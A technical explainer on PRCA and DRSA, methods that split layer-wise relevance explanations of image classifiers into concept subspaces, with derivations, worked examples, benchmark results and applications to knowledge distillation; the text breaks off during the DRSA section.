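# PRCA and DRSA: splitting a neural network's relevance explanation into concept subspaces

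## How a relevance explanation can be split by concept

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) and disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) are methods in explainable AI, the study of why machine-learning models produce their outputs. Each splits an existing explanation of a neural network's prediction into parts that, ideally, a person can read as separate concepts. Pattarawat Chormai, Jan Herrmann, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon posted the methods as a preprint in December 2022 and published them in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

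The PRCA and DRSA paper uses the example of a picture that an image classifier labels "basketball". The usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. Here it highlights the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball all at once. It shows where the evidence is, but not how many kinds of evidence there are, or how much of the score came from the ball and how much from the court. Knowing these contributions matters to anyone who wants to rely on the classifier, because a network that depends on the court may fail to recognise a basketball lying in the grass.

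### Attribution and relevance

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a score for every class. In a convolutional network that processes images, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one filter's response at every position in the image. The values at a single position across all $D$ channels form the activation vector $a$.

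Attribution divides the score for a class among the pixels, or among the neurons of some layer. Each one's share is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, fixed the meaning of the signs: positive relevance is evidence that the thing is present, negative relevance is evidence against it. They also introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. A neuron $j$ that already has relevance $R_j$ hands it down to its inputs in proportion to what each of them delivered:

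$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} \, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to $j$. $R_i$ is the total relevance that neuron $i$ receives from the layer above. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1. Their sum is 3, so the first input gets 4/3 of the relevance, or 8, and the second gets −1/3 of it, or −2. The second input's relevance has the opposite sign to the neuron's because that input reduced the sum.

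The two shares still add to 6, because the fractions always add to one. When the rule is applied at every layer, the relevance scores in each layer sum to the score being explained. This property is called conservation, and it holds exactly when the neurons have no bias, a constant that a neuron adds regardless of its inputs. Practitioners mostly use variants of the basic rule. LRP-ε adds a small term to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive connections.

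Bach and colleagues pointed out that many different divisions of a score satisfy conservation, and that some of them make little sense. One of their counterexamples divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If a linear classifier adds 3 and −1 to reach a score of 2, this rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, but the feature that counted against the class now appears to support it. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that various rules can meet, rather than as one formula. A division by concept can also conserve the score and still be misleading.

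### Explaining in two steps

An ordinary heatmap goes from the score straight to the pixels. To split it, PRCA and DRSA stop on the way, at an intermediate layer where groups of neurons $h_1, \dots, h_K$ stand for $K$ concepts. If $\mathcal{E}$ is an attribution method, $y$ the score and $x$ the image, the calculation is

$$(R_k)_k = \mathcal{E}(y, h), \qquad (R_{pk})_p = \mathcal{E}(R_k, x).$$

The first step attributes the score to the concepts, giving each concept $k$ a relevance $R_k$. The second step treats each $R_k$ as a score and attributes it to the pixels. This produces $K$ heatmaps, one per concept, in which $R_{pk}$ is pixel $p$'s contribution to the score through concept $k$.

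Under LRP, the $K$ heatmaps add up, pixel by pixel, to the ordinary heatmap: $\sum_k R_{pk} = R_p$. The lower layers always divide relevance in the same proportions, so propagating it in $K$ parts and adding the results is the same as propagating it all at once. The equality also holds for Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to that input, as long as the parts of the network below and above the chosen layer are both piecewise linear.

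With two other popular methods, the $K$ concept heatmaps may not add up to the original heatmap. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a pixel adds to the score over all combinations of the other pixels. An exact two-step explanation with either method would still sum correctly, because both methods are linear in the function they explain and the $R_k$ together make up the score. But the exact version nests one slow calculation inside another. Chormai, Herrmann, Müller and Montavon replace it with a shortcut that freezes the model's response to each concept at its value for the actual image and lets only the concept's activation vary. The true response also changes as pixels fade or disappear, so the shortcut distributes relevance somewhat differently across the pixels, and the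 $K$ heatmaps in general no longer add up to the original. The total over all pixels and concepts still equals the score if both parts of the network give zero for a zero input.

LRP is also faster than Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values. Splitting requires computing $K$ heatmaps per image, which multiplies the running time of any method by $K$. LRP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per heatmap. The running time of Integrated Gradients grows with the number of steps along its path, while sampled Shapley values take longer with more input features and more sampled orderings.

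### Concept relevance propagation

A two-step explanation on top of LRP already existed. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, a paper that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, let relevance flow back only through chosen channels. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), puts a filter into the LRP rule:

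$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} \, m_j \, R_j$$

The mask $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. All the relevance that reaches the pixels has then passed through that channel, and its sum measures how much the channel contributed. A user can mask several layers at once, for instance to measure how much "fur" in a hidden layer contributed to "dog" at the output.

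One CRP example uses a photograph of a northern flicker, a speckled woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap mainly marked the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. CRP divided the evidence among channels the researchers could name: a red spot and black eyes on the head, two kinds of dots on the torso, and elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most.

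A heatmap shows where a channel mattered, but not what concept it represents. To identify the concept, researchers commonly look at the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction, and mask out the irrelevant parts. The two methods can select different images. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the team examined filters that responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe. The images chosen by activation suggested that these filters detected white strokes. The images chosen by relevance showed that the network used them for white strokes in written characters, which is why the filters helped it exploit watermarks on several classes of object.

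In a user study, such explanations helped people judge whether a feature had influenced a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues prepared two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether the border had influenced a prediction. Twenty-five participants used each explanation method. Those who saw CRP heatmaps and example images recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%, and plain LRP also had significantly lower overall accuracy than CRP. However, participants rated the CRP explanations lowest for clarity. The CRP group also saw example images that the other groups did not, so the splitting alone may not account for the whole gain.

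CRP treats each channel of the network as a concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption "for simplicity" and concede elsewhere that a concept may well be spread over a set of filters, or lie in a subspace that several filters span. A single neuron can also encode several unrelated features, as *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) observes. *PURE* splits such neurons into "virtual" ones by tracing the part of the network that feeds each feature. When channels and concepts don't match one to one, a filter that only switches channels on and off will often fail to isolate a single concept.

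Merging channels that respond to the same things does not solve the problem, because the network may use those channels differently. Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of filters that all reacted to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the filters for round buttons mostly had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. A good division into concepts therefore has to account for both what activates a filter and how the network uses it.

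### The virtual layer

PRCA and DRSA let a concept be any set of directions in activation space, so it can mix channels in any proportions. LRP can assign relevance only to quantities that the network computes, and the network has no neuron for such a mixture. Both methods therefore add a layer that computes the mixtures and then immediately converts them back to the original activations.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, used the same method on sound recordings, because a heatmap over the time points of a waveform means little to a human listener. They attached a Fourier transform, which re-expresses the signal as frequencies, followed by its inverse. The classifier received the same input as before, but relevance could now be traced one step further back, to the frequencies. For a network that classified speakers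 by sex, relevance over time was spread almost evenly across the loud stretches, while relevance over frequency was concentrated between 180 and 200 Hz and at the harmonics above, which is typical of female voices. The method requires a transform with an exact inverse. *CENDRe* (2026), a recent method for extracting concepts, extends such layers to two further transforms but leaves out the continuous wavelet transform because it has no exact inverse.

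Vielhaben and colleagues fixed their transform in advance. In PRCA and DRSA it is a matrix $U$ that an algorithm fits to the network. $U$ has $D$ rows and $D$ columns and is orthogonal: its columns have length one and stand at right angles to one another. That makes the inverse easy, since it is just the transpose, $U^\top$. The columns fall into blocks,

$$U = (U_1 \,|\, \dots \,|\, U_K),$$

and each block spans the subspace of one concept. The virtual layer computes $h_k = U_k^\top a$ for every block and then rebuilds the activations as $a' = \sum_k U_k h_k = U U^\top a = a$. Nothing downstream changes, and the prediction stays the same.

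### The relevance of a subspace

To find $R_k$, we start with the relevance $R_j$ that LRP assigns to channel $j$ of the rebuilt activations and write it as a product, $R_j = a'_j c_j$. The numbers $c_j$ form the context vector $c$, which describes how the model responds to each activation. This factorization requires that a channel with zero activation has zero relevance, which the standard LRP rules guarantee because they all contain the activation as a factor.

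Now apply the basic LRP rule to the second half of the virtual layer. Entry $i$ of $h_k$ feeds channel $j$ with weight $U_{k,ji}$, and everything that feeds channel $j$ adds up to $a'_j$. So entry $i$ receives

$$R_{ki} = \sum_j \frac{h_{ki}\, U_{k,ji}}{a'_j} \, a'_j c_j = h_{ki} \sum_j U_{k,ji}\, c_j .$$

The activation $a'_j$ cancels, and the remaining sum is entry $i$ of $U_k^\top c$. Adding over all entries of the block gives

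$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

A concept's share of the relevance is the inner product of the activation vector and the context vector after both are projected onto the concept's subspace. The share is large and positive when the input expresses the concept strongly and the model responds to it in the same direction. It is negative when the two projected vectors point in opposite directions, and zero when either one is zero. For a whole image, a concept's share is the sum of its shares at all positions.

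Conservation takes one line to prove:

$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top \Big( \sum_k U_k U_k^\top \Big) c = a^\top U U^\top c = a^\top c = \sum_j R_j .$$

The third step requires the matrix to be orthogonal; otherwise, the shares would generally not sum to the total relevance. For given $a$ and $c$, $R_k$ depends only on the subspace spanned by the columns of $U_k$, because rotating the columns within that subspace leaves $U_k U_k^\top$ unchanged. If the context vector is a non-negative multiple of the activation vector, $c = \xi a$, then $R_k = \xi \lVert U_k^\top a \rVert^2$, which is never negative. A share can therefore be negative only when the model's response, represented by $c$, is not such a multiple of $a$.

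The split also works with attribution methods other than LRP. With Gradient × Input, $c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, and with Integrated Gradients, it is that gradient averaged along the integration path. The Shapley value does not factor as neatly, so the method first computes a Shapley value for each whole channel and then uses an LRP step to pass it on to the concepts.

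The inner product within a subspace can also explain quantities other than a class score. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, apply it to the log-ratio between the probabilities of a network's most likely and second most likely classes. They subtract the mean from the activations and note that a plain gradient can serve as $c$. They use the same algebra for a purpose beyond explanation, which is to train a small model on the relevant parts of a large one.

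CRP drops out as a special case. Let each column of $U_k$ be a standard basis vector, with a 1 for one channel and 0 for all the others. Then $U_k^\top a$ simply picks out the activations of the chosen channels, $U_k^\top c$ picks out their responses, and

$$R_k = \sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} a_j c_j = \sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} R_j .$$

When the columns of $U_k$ are standard basis vectors, $R_k$ is the summed relevance of the chosen channels. Passing $R_k$ back through the first half of the virtual layer gives channel $j$ the amount $a_j (U_k U_k^\top c)_j$. With standard basis vectors, this equals $R_j$ for a chosen channel and zero for any other, exactly as under CRP's mask. PRCA and DRSA therefore add the learned rotation to CRP.

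### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations $a = (3, 1)$ and context vector $c = (0, 2)$. The first channel is strongly active, but the model does not respond to it, so its relevance is $3 \times 0 = 0$. The second channel's relevance is $1 \times 2 = 2$. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the two concepts along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Direction | Activation | Response | Relevance |
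|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
| $(-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | −1.41 | 1.41 | −2 |

Both pairs sum to 2, but the channels show one piece of evidence for the class, while the rotated axes show twice as much evidence for it, partly offset by evidence against it.

The difference carries over to the heatmaps. As relevance propagates back towards the input, the first concept assigns 3 to channel 1 and 1 to channel 2, and the second assigns −3 and 1. These add up to the original 0 and 2, but each concept's heatmap highlights the pixels behind channel 1, which get no relevance through that channel in the ordinary heatmap. A badly chosen rotation can thus fill the concept heatmaps with features that the model ignores, in amounts that cancel only when the maps are added together.

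As the axes rotate through other angles, the share of a single direction ranges from about −2.16 to 4.16, while the total remains 2. Conservation holds for every rotation, so choosing among them requires another criterion. PRCA is designed to find the one subspace with the most relevance on average, and DRSA to find several subspaces that are relevant for different inputs.

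## The single most relevant subspace: PRCA

PRCA splits activation space in two: a subspace whose number of dimensions $d$ the user picks, and everything at right angles to it. Let $U$ now stand for the $D \times d$ matrix whose columns span that one subspace. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for the $U$ that solves

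$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\big[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I_d .$$

The quantity in brackets is the subspace's relevance for one activation vector and its context vector. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many such pairs, usually from images of a single class. Without the constraint, making the columns longer would raise the score even if the subspace stayed the same.

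### Deriving the solution

The problem has an exact solution. Rearranging the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a^\top U U^\top c] = \mathrm{Tr}\big(U^\top \mathbb{E}[c a^\top]\, U\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(U^\top \Sigma\, U\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top].$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A matrix and its transpose have the same trace, so the symmetric matrix $\Sigma$ can replace $\mathbb{E}[ca^\top]$ if we include a factor of one half.

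A symmetric matrix has $D$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another. These are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which it does so. Take $d = 1$ first. Any direction $u$ of length one is a mixture of the eigenvectors, with weights $\alpha_i$ whose squares add to one, so its average relevance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top \Sigma\, u = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lambda_i \alpha_i^2 .$$

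This is a weighted average of the halved eigenvalues, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest one. For a subspace with $d > 1$ dimensions, the solution is the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the subspace's relevance is half the sum of those eigenvalues. A standard solver finds the eigenvectors together. Increasing $d$ adds new directions without changing the earlier ones.

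If we replace $c$ with $a$, $\Sigma$ becomes $2\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and PRCA becomes uncentred PCA, which is principal component analysis without subtracting the mean. While PCA finds the directions along which the activations are largest, PRCA finds those along which the activations and the model's response are both large and have the same sign.

### More relevance than the whole prediction

In the earlier example, with $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, the matrix is

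$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 8.32 and −4.32. The best direction, roughly $(0.58, 0.81)$, therefore carries 4.16, and the direction at right angles to it carries −2.16. As before, the two sum to 2, so the best direction alone has more than twice the total relevance.

For a single pair of vectors there is a simple formula:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top c + \lVert a \rVert \lVert c \rVert\big), \qquad R_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top c - \lVert a \rVert \lVert c \rVert\big).$$

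For a single image, the best direction bisects the angle between $a$ and $c$. It nearly always carries more than the total relevance, leaving a negative remainder, because $\lVert a \rVert \lVert c \rVert$ is larger than $a^\top c$ unless the two vectors point the same way. With many images, one direction has to serve them all, so the surplus is usually smaller, but it can remain. The halved eigenvalues add up to the average total relevance, so the leading ones exceed that total whenever the trailing ones have a negative sum.

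The remainder may cancel part of a component's relevance, so that relevance is not a percentage of the prediction explained. Features the model ignores can also still appear in the heatmap when relevance is maximised. Of the 4.16 in relevance, 2.85 goes to channel 1, which the model does not respond to.

### How the researchers tested it

Chormai and colleagues ran PRCA separately for each of 50 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and seven from Places365, a collection of scenes. For each class, they drew 500 training images at random and picked 20 positions per image in the chosen layer's grid, which gave 10,000 activation vectors and as many context vectors. They fitted the subspace to these vectors and tested it on images that neither the network nor PRCA had seen. They used two versions of VGG16 and a newer classifier, NFNet-F0, for ImageNet, and ResNet18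 for Places365.

The researchers tested each heatmap by patch-flipping. They cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and ranked the squares by their relevance in the heatmap. They then removed the squares in growing batches, most relevant first, and filled each hole with colours from its surroundings. After every batch they recorded the network's output for the class, counting negative outputs as zero. If the highest-ranked squares are the ones the network relies on, the output drops sharply in the early batches, and the area under the patch-flipping curve (AUPC) is small.

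The baselines were also single directions: a random one, the first component of uncentred PCA, and the most relevant channel, selected as in CRP. In the table below, "Full activations" means the ordinary heatmap, without a subspace. Lower scores are better.

| Network and attribution method | Full activations | Random direction | Most relevant channel | PCA | PRCA | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
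| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.97 | 9.28 | 7.67 | 7.92 | 5.36 | ±0.30 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 4.98 | 8.22 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 4.91 | ±0.28 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 5.46 | 4.55 | 6.64 | 3.84 | ±0.10 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.30 | 8.82 | 7.30 | 6.07 | 5.75 | ±0.29 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 4.98 | 8.06 | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.56 | ±0.27 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 4.81 | 3.98 | 3.89 | 3.80 | ±0.42 |

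The first row shows PRCA's best result, where a single PRCA direction ranked the patches better than all 512 of the layer's channels together. Removing patches in random order from a broader sample of ImageNet pictures gave this network a score of 8.32, so the best single channel and the PCA direction were only slightly better than chance.

PRCA had the lowest score of the four single directions in all six settings, but it beat the full activations in only two, and in one of those the gap was 0.07, well within the error bars. It clearly beat PCA only in the three ImageNet settings that used LRP. Its lead over PCA was 0.09 on ResNet18, far smaller than the error bar of 0.42, and about 0.3 with Shapley values, roughly the size of the error bars.

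Patch-flipping scores also depend on the patch size and the method of hiding pixels. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) cites many studies in which changing one or the other significantly changed the outcome. Chormai and colleagues used one patch size and one method of hiding pixels throughout.

### Why less can be better

Discarding 511 of 512 dimensions can improve a heatmap. The researchers attribute this to inhibitory signals in the full activations, meaning evidence against the class, which hide mildly relevant features in the ordinary heatmap. The leading PRCA components leave out most of this counter-evidence (the −2.16 in the example above). On the TorchVision VGG16 with LRP, PRCA also had the lowest AUPC of the four methods for larger subspaces.

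A second experiment measured the average relevance that each direction carried to the pixels. On the same network, the full activations carried 11.47, the PRCA component 13.63, PCA's direction 1.81, and the best single channel 0.97. A random direction carried 0.02, about 1/512 of the total, as expected. PRCA exceeded the full activations in all six settings. The comparison is partly circular because PRCA maximises this quantity, but it confirms that the solution generalises to images outside the fitting set. On NFNet-F0, PCA's direction, which has the largest activations, had an average relevance of −2.22. This helps explain why PCA did worse than a random direction on that network in the patch-flipping test.

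More relevance did not always make a better heatmap. With Shapley values on the TorchVision VGG16, the PRCA component had a relevance of 44.69, which was 2.6 times the 17.22 of the full activations and a far larger surplus than with LRP. But its AUPC was worse, at 5.75 against 5.30, meaning that removing the patches it highlighted lowered the network's output more slowly.

### Manipulated heatmaps

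If the first component captures the core of the evidence for a class, it might also survive an attack on the explanation. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) introduced such an attack: a barely visible change to an image that leaves the network's output almost the same but turns the heatmap into any picture the attacker likes. An optimiser adjusts the image $x'$ to make

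$$\lVert \mathcal{E}(x') - \mathcal{E}_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $\mathcal{E}(x')$ is the heatmap, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{target}}$ the one the attacker wants, and $p$ the network's class probabilities.

Chormai and colleagues attacked 50 validation images of Tibetan terriers in this way, using LRP and the TorchVision VGG16. Each target was the heatmap of a random image from another class, rescaled so that the total relevance stayed about the same. The manipulated heatmaps ended up closer to the targets than to the originals. They then split each manipulated heatmap into the part that flowed through the first PRCA component and the rest. The PRCA part still showed the features of the original heatmap and was, on average, closer to the original than to the target. In the rest, the positive relevance looked like the target,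 and the negative relevance looked like the original with its sign reversed.

That last finding is to be expected, because the two parts must add up to the manipulated heatmap. If the whole resembles the target and the first part resembles the original, the rest must resemble the target minus the original. The small change in the first component is more informative. PRCA gave only limited protection, though, and its heatmap also came to resemble the target as the researchers added more components.

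These results cover one class of dog at one layer of one network. The comparison did not include a PCA direction or a random one, so it cannot show whether PRCA's component is unusually stable. A direction fitted to terriers may simply have little to do with features taken from other classes. The attack also did not target the component itself, which an attacker who knew about PRCA could try. Chormai and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It offers a clue to where in the network a manipulation takes effect, but it does not provide a defence.

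### Distilling small expert models

In January 2026, Chormai and colleagues used PRCA for knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Their method, SubDistill, is for cases where the student needs only a few of the teacher's classes, such as five kinds of wading bird out of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A small student that copies everything in the teacher's hidden layers uses much of its capacity on features it doesn't need. PRCA can pick out the part of those layers that is relevant to the chosen classes, so the student can copy only that part.

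The original PRCA worked poorly for the quantity to be explained here, the margin, which is the log-ratio between the teacher's top two classes. The researchers kept only the leading PRCA directions at one layer of a ResNet18 and measured how well the network could still tell cat breeds apart. Accuracy rose slowly, levelled off, and returned to normal only after they added directions with negative eigenvalues. With the leading directions alone, accuracy was reasonable for two classes, which had much larger margins than the rest, and close to zero for the others. PRCA maximises an average, and a class with a large margin can contribute more relevance to that average, so the leading directions mostly served the classes that the network already separated easily.

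The new objective adds two terms. With $\tilde a$ for the activations after subtracting their mean, it is

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \tilde a^\top U U^\top c \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \lVert U^\top \tilde a \rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\, \lVert U^\top c \rVert^2 \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I_d .$$

The added terms reward directions in which the activations are large or the response is strong, whether or not the two agree. To see that no direction can now have a negative score, take any direction $v$ and write $g = v^\top \tilde a$ and $h = v^\top c$. Completing the square gives

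$$gh + \tfrac{1}{\beta} g^2 + \beta h^2 = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big(g + \tfrac{\beta h}{2}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\beta h^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The solution is again the leading eigenvectors, now of $\mathbb{E}[\tilde a c^\top + c \tilde a^\top] + \tfrac{2}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[\tilde a \tilde a^\top] + 2\beta\, \mathbb{E}[cc^\top]$. The researchers set $\beta$ to put activations and responses on the same scale. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the activation term dominates and the method becomes PCA.

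The two-channel example shows the effect if we skip the centring, since centring a single vector makes no sense. The best direction and its perpendicular stay where they were, but their scores change from 4.16 and −2.16 to 12.49 and 2.16. Evidence against the class now adds to a direction's score, though it counts for a third as much as equally strong evidence in favour. The resulting subspace better summarises what the network needs to decide, though it is no longer the one with the most relevance. On the cat breeds, about 100 dimensions were enough to restore the original accuracy.

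#### Training the student

The researchers compute $U$ from the teacher before training starts, with as many dimensions as the student's layer has channels. If $s$ is the student's activation vector at that layer, the student then learns to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert V(s - \mu_s) - U^\top (a - \mu_a) \big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_a$ are the mean activations and $V$ is a square orthogonal matrix that training adjusts along with the student. Because $V$ can only rotate or reflect, it cannot make up for a poor student by stretching some directions and squashing others. The student itself has to reproduce the geometry of the teacher's subspace. SubDistill usually applies this loss at four layers, scales each by the size of the teacher's signal there, and adds a loss that matches the two networks' output probabilities.

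The baselines were a student that copied only the teacher's outputs and three established methods that also match hidden layers. The gains were largest when the teacher was a large WideResNet101 and the student was a MobileNetV4, a network built for phones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show SubDistill with PRCA replaced by another way of choosing $U$.

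| Task | Teacher | Best baseline | SubDistill | With PCA | With a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wading birds | 98.4 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Trucks | 93.6 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Domestic cats | 74.8 | 66.4 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 |

With a quarter of the training images, SubDistill's wading-bird student still reached 91.2%, against 80.8% for the best baseline. The advantage shrank for smaller students of a ResNet18 teacher, and one baseline scored slightly higher on the cats, with 65.9% to SubDistill's 65.7%. In another comparison on wading birds, also with a ResNet18 teacher, the SubDistill student's heatmaps matched the teacher's more closely than the other students' heatmaps did.

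PRCA accounts for little of SubDistill's advantage. Across six tasks, three of them from the small-image dataset CIFAR-100, PRCA beat PCA by an average of only 0.15 percentage points, and PCA was two points better on the cat task. Even with a random subspace, SubDistill beat every baseline on all six. Removing the centring of the student's activations lowered performance much more, by 3.4 to 13.2 points. Most of the advantage seems to come from how SubDistill matches the two networks, and a smaller part from choosing the directions that matter. The researchers suggest that $\beta$ may need tuning for each task.

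#### Training data with a false cue

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested the same methods on misleading data. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the bird pictures. In the training images the digit indicated the species, with 0 for spoonbill, 1 for flamingo and so on, but in the test images it was random, so a student that relied on the digits would do poorly on the test. The teachers had learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures and were hardly affected by the digits.

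When every training image had a digit, the MobileNetV4 student trained with SubDistill scored 66.9%, compared with 32.0% for the best baseline and 20% for guessing. For the ResNet18 pair, SubDistill scored 86.4% and the best baseline 61.6%. With digits on half the images, SubDistill stayed above 90% for all three pairs of networks. The researchers also covered or replaced parts of the images to see what the students relied on. In the ResNet18 pair, the SubDistill student still relied mainly on the bird, while the two baseline students they examined relied mostly on the corner.

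These are large gaps, but the conditions were artificial. The cue was a pasted digit, and all the methods had a validation set with random digits, which someone with an unnoticed cue in their data would not have. None of the baselines was designed to resist false cues. The benchmark also tested SubDistill only as a whole, without swapping PRCA for PCA, so it does not show how much of the robustness comes from choosing the relevant subspace.

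## Several subspaces at once: DRSA

PRCA returns a single subspace, so it can pick out the strongest evidence for "basketball" but cannot separate the ball from the court. DRSA divides the whole activation space into $K$ orthogonal subspaces. Its objective favors divisions in which each subspace is highly relevant for some inputs rather than mildly relevant for all.

### The objective

Let $R_{k,n}$ be the relevance of subspace $k$ for data point $n$. Chormai and colleagues keep only its positive part, $R^+_{k,n} = \max(0, R_{k,n})$, and combine these values with generalised means. For $N$ numbers, the generalised mean with power $p$ is

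$$\mathbb{M}^p[x] = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} x_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Power 1 gives the ordinary average. Higher powers pull the result towards the largest value and lower powers pull it towards the smallest. DRSA uses power 2 over the data points and power 0.5 over the subspaces:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\, \mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\big[R^+_{k,n}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I_D .$$

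Suppose there are two subspaces and two images, and each image has a total relevance of 4. The table shows the scores for three ways of dividing this relevance between the subspaces.

| Subspace 1 (image A, image B) | Subspace 2 (image A, image B) | DRSA score | Score with power 2 over subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 2.83 |

In the first row, each subspace specialises in one image and gets $\sqrt{(16 + 0)/2} = 2.83$. In the second, both subspaces share both images and each gets 2. An ordinary average over the images would give 2 in either case, so the preference for specialisation comes from the power of 2. In the third row, one subspace gets all the relevance. The two subspaces then get 4 and 0, which power 0.5 combines into $\big((\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{0})/2\big)^2 = 1$. If the power over the subspaces were also 2, the third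 row would tie with the first.

If the negative values were kept, squaring would count strong counter-evidence as support. But dropping them means that maximizing the objective favors subspaces that partly cancel each other, where the activations and responses allow it. Conservation requires the two relevances of an image to sum to 4, but one of them can be 6 if the other is −2. If subspace 1 has 6 and −2 on the two images and subspace 2 has −2 and 6, the score rises to 4.24.

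In practice, the data points are the same 10,000 activation vectors per class that PRCA uses. Each vector comes from one position in an image rather than the whole image, so the ball and the court in one photograph are different data points. DRSA benefits from assigning them to different subspaces.

### The algorithm

PRCA's solution comes straight from an eigenvalue solver. DRSA has no such formula, and its objective can have several local maxima, so Chormai and colleagues search for a good division step by step:

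1. Divide all activation vectors by one constant and all context vectors by another, based on their typical size. This rescales every relevance equally, so the best $U$ stays the same, but it makes the search more stable.
2. Draw a random $D \times D$ orthogonal matrix and cut its columns into $K$ blocks.
3. Change the matrix slightly in the direction that raises the objective (gradient ascent). This usually spoils the right angles between the columns.
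4. Restore the right angles by replacing $U$ with $U(U^\top U)^{-1/2}$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 5,000 iterations.
6. Do three such runs from different random matrices, keep the one with the highest objective, and sort its blocks by average relevance.

On an Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card, this took about 10 minutes for the 512 channels of VGG16 and about an hour for the 1,536 channels of NFNet-F0.

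Under certain conditions DRSA turns into independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals. The context vector must equal the activation vector, each subspace must have one dimension, and the power over subspaces must be 2 instead of 0.5. The activations must also be "whitened", meaning that they have a mean of zero, a variance of one in every direction and no correlations. The relevance of direction $u_k$ is then $(u_k^\top a)^2$, and maximising the objective amounts to maximising

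$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[(u_k^\top a)^4\big].$$

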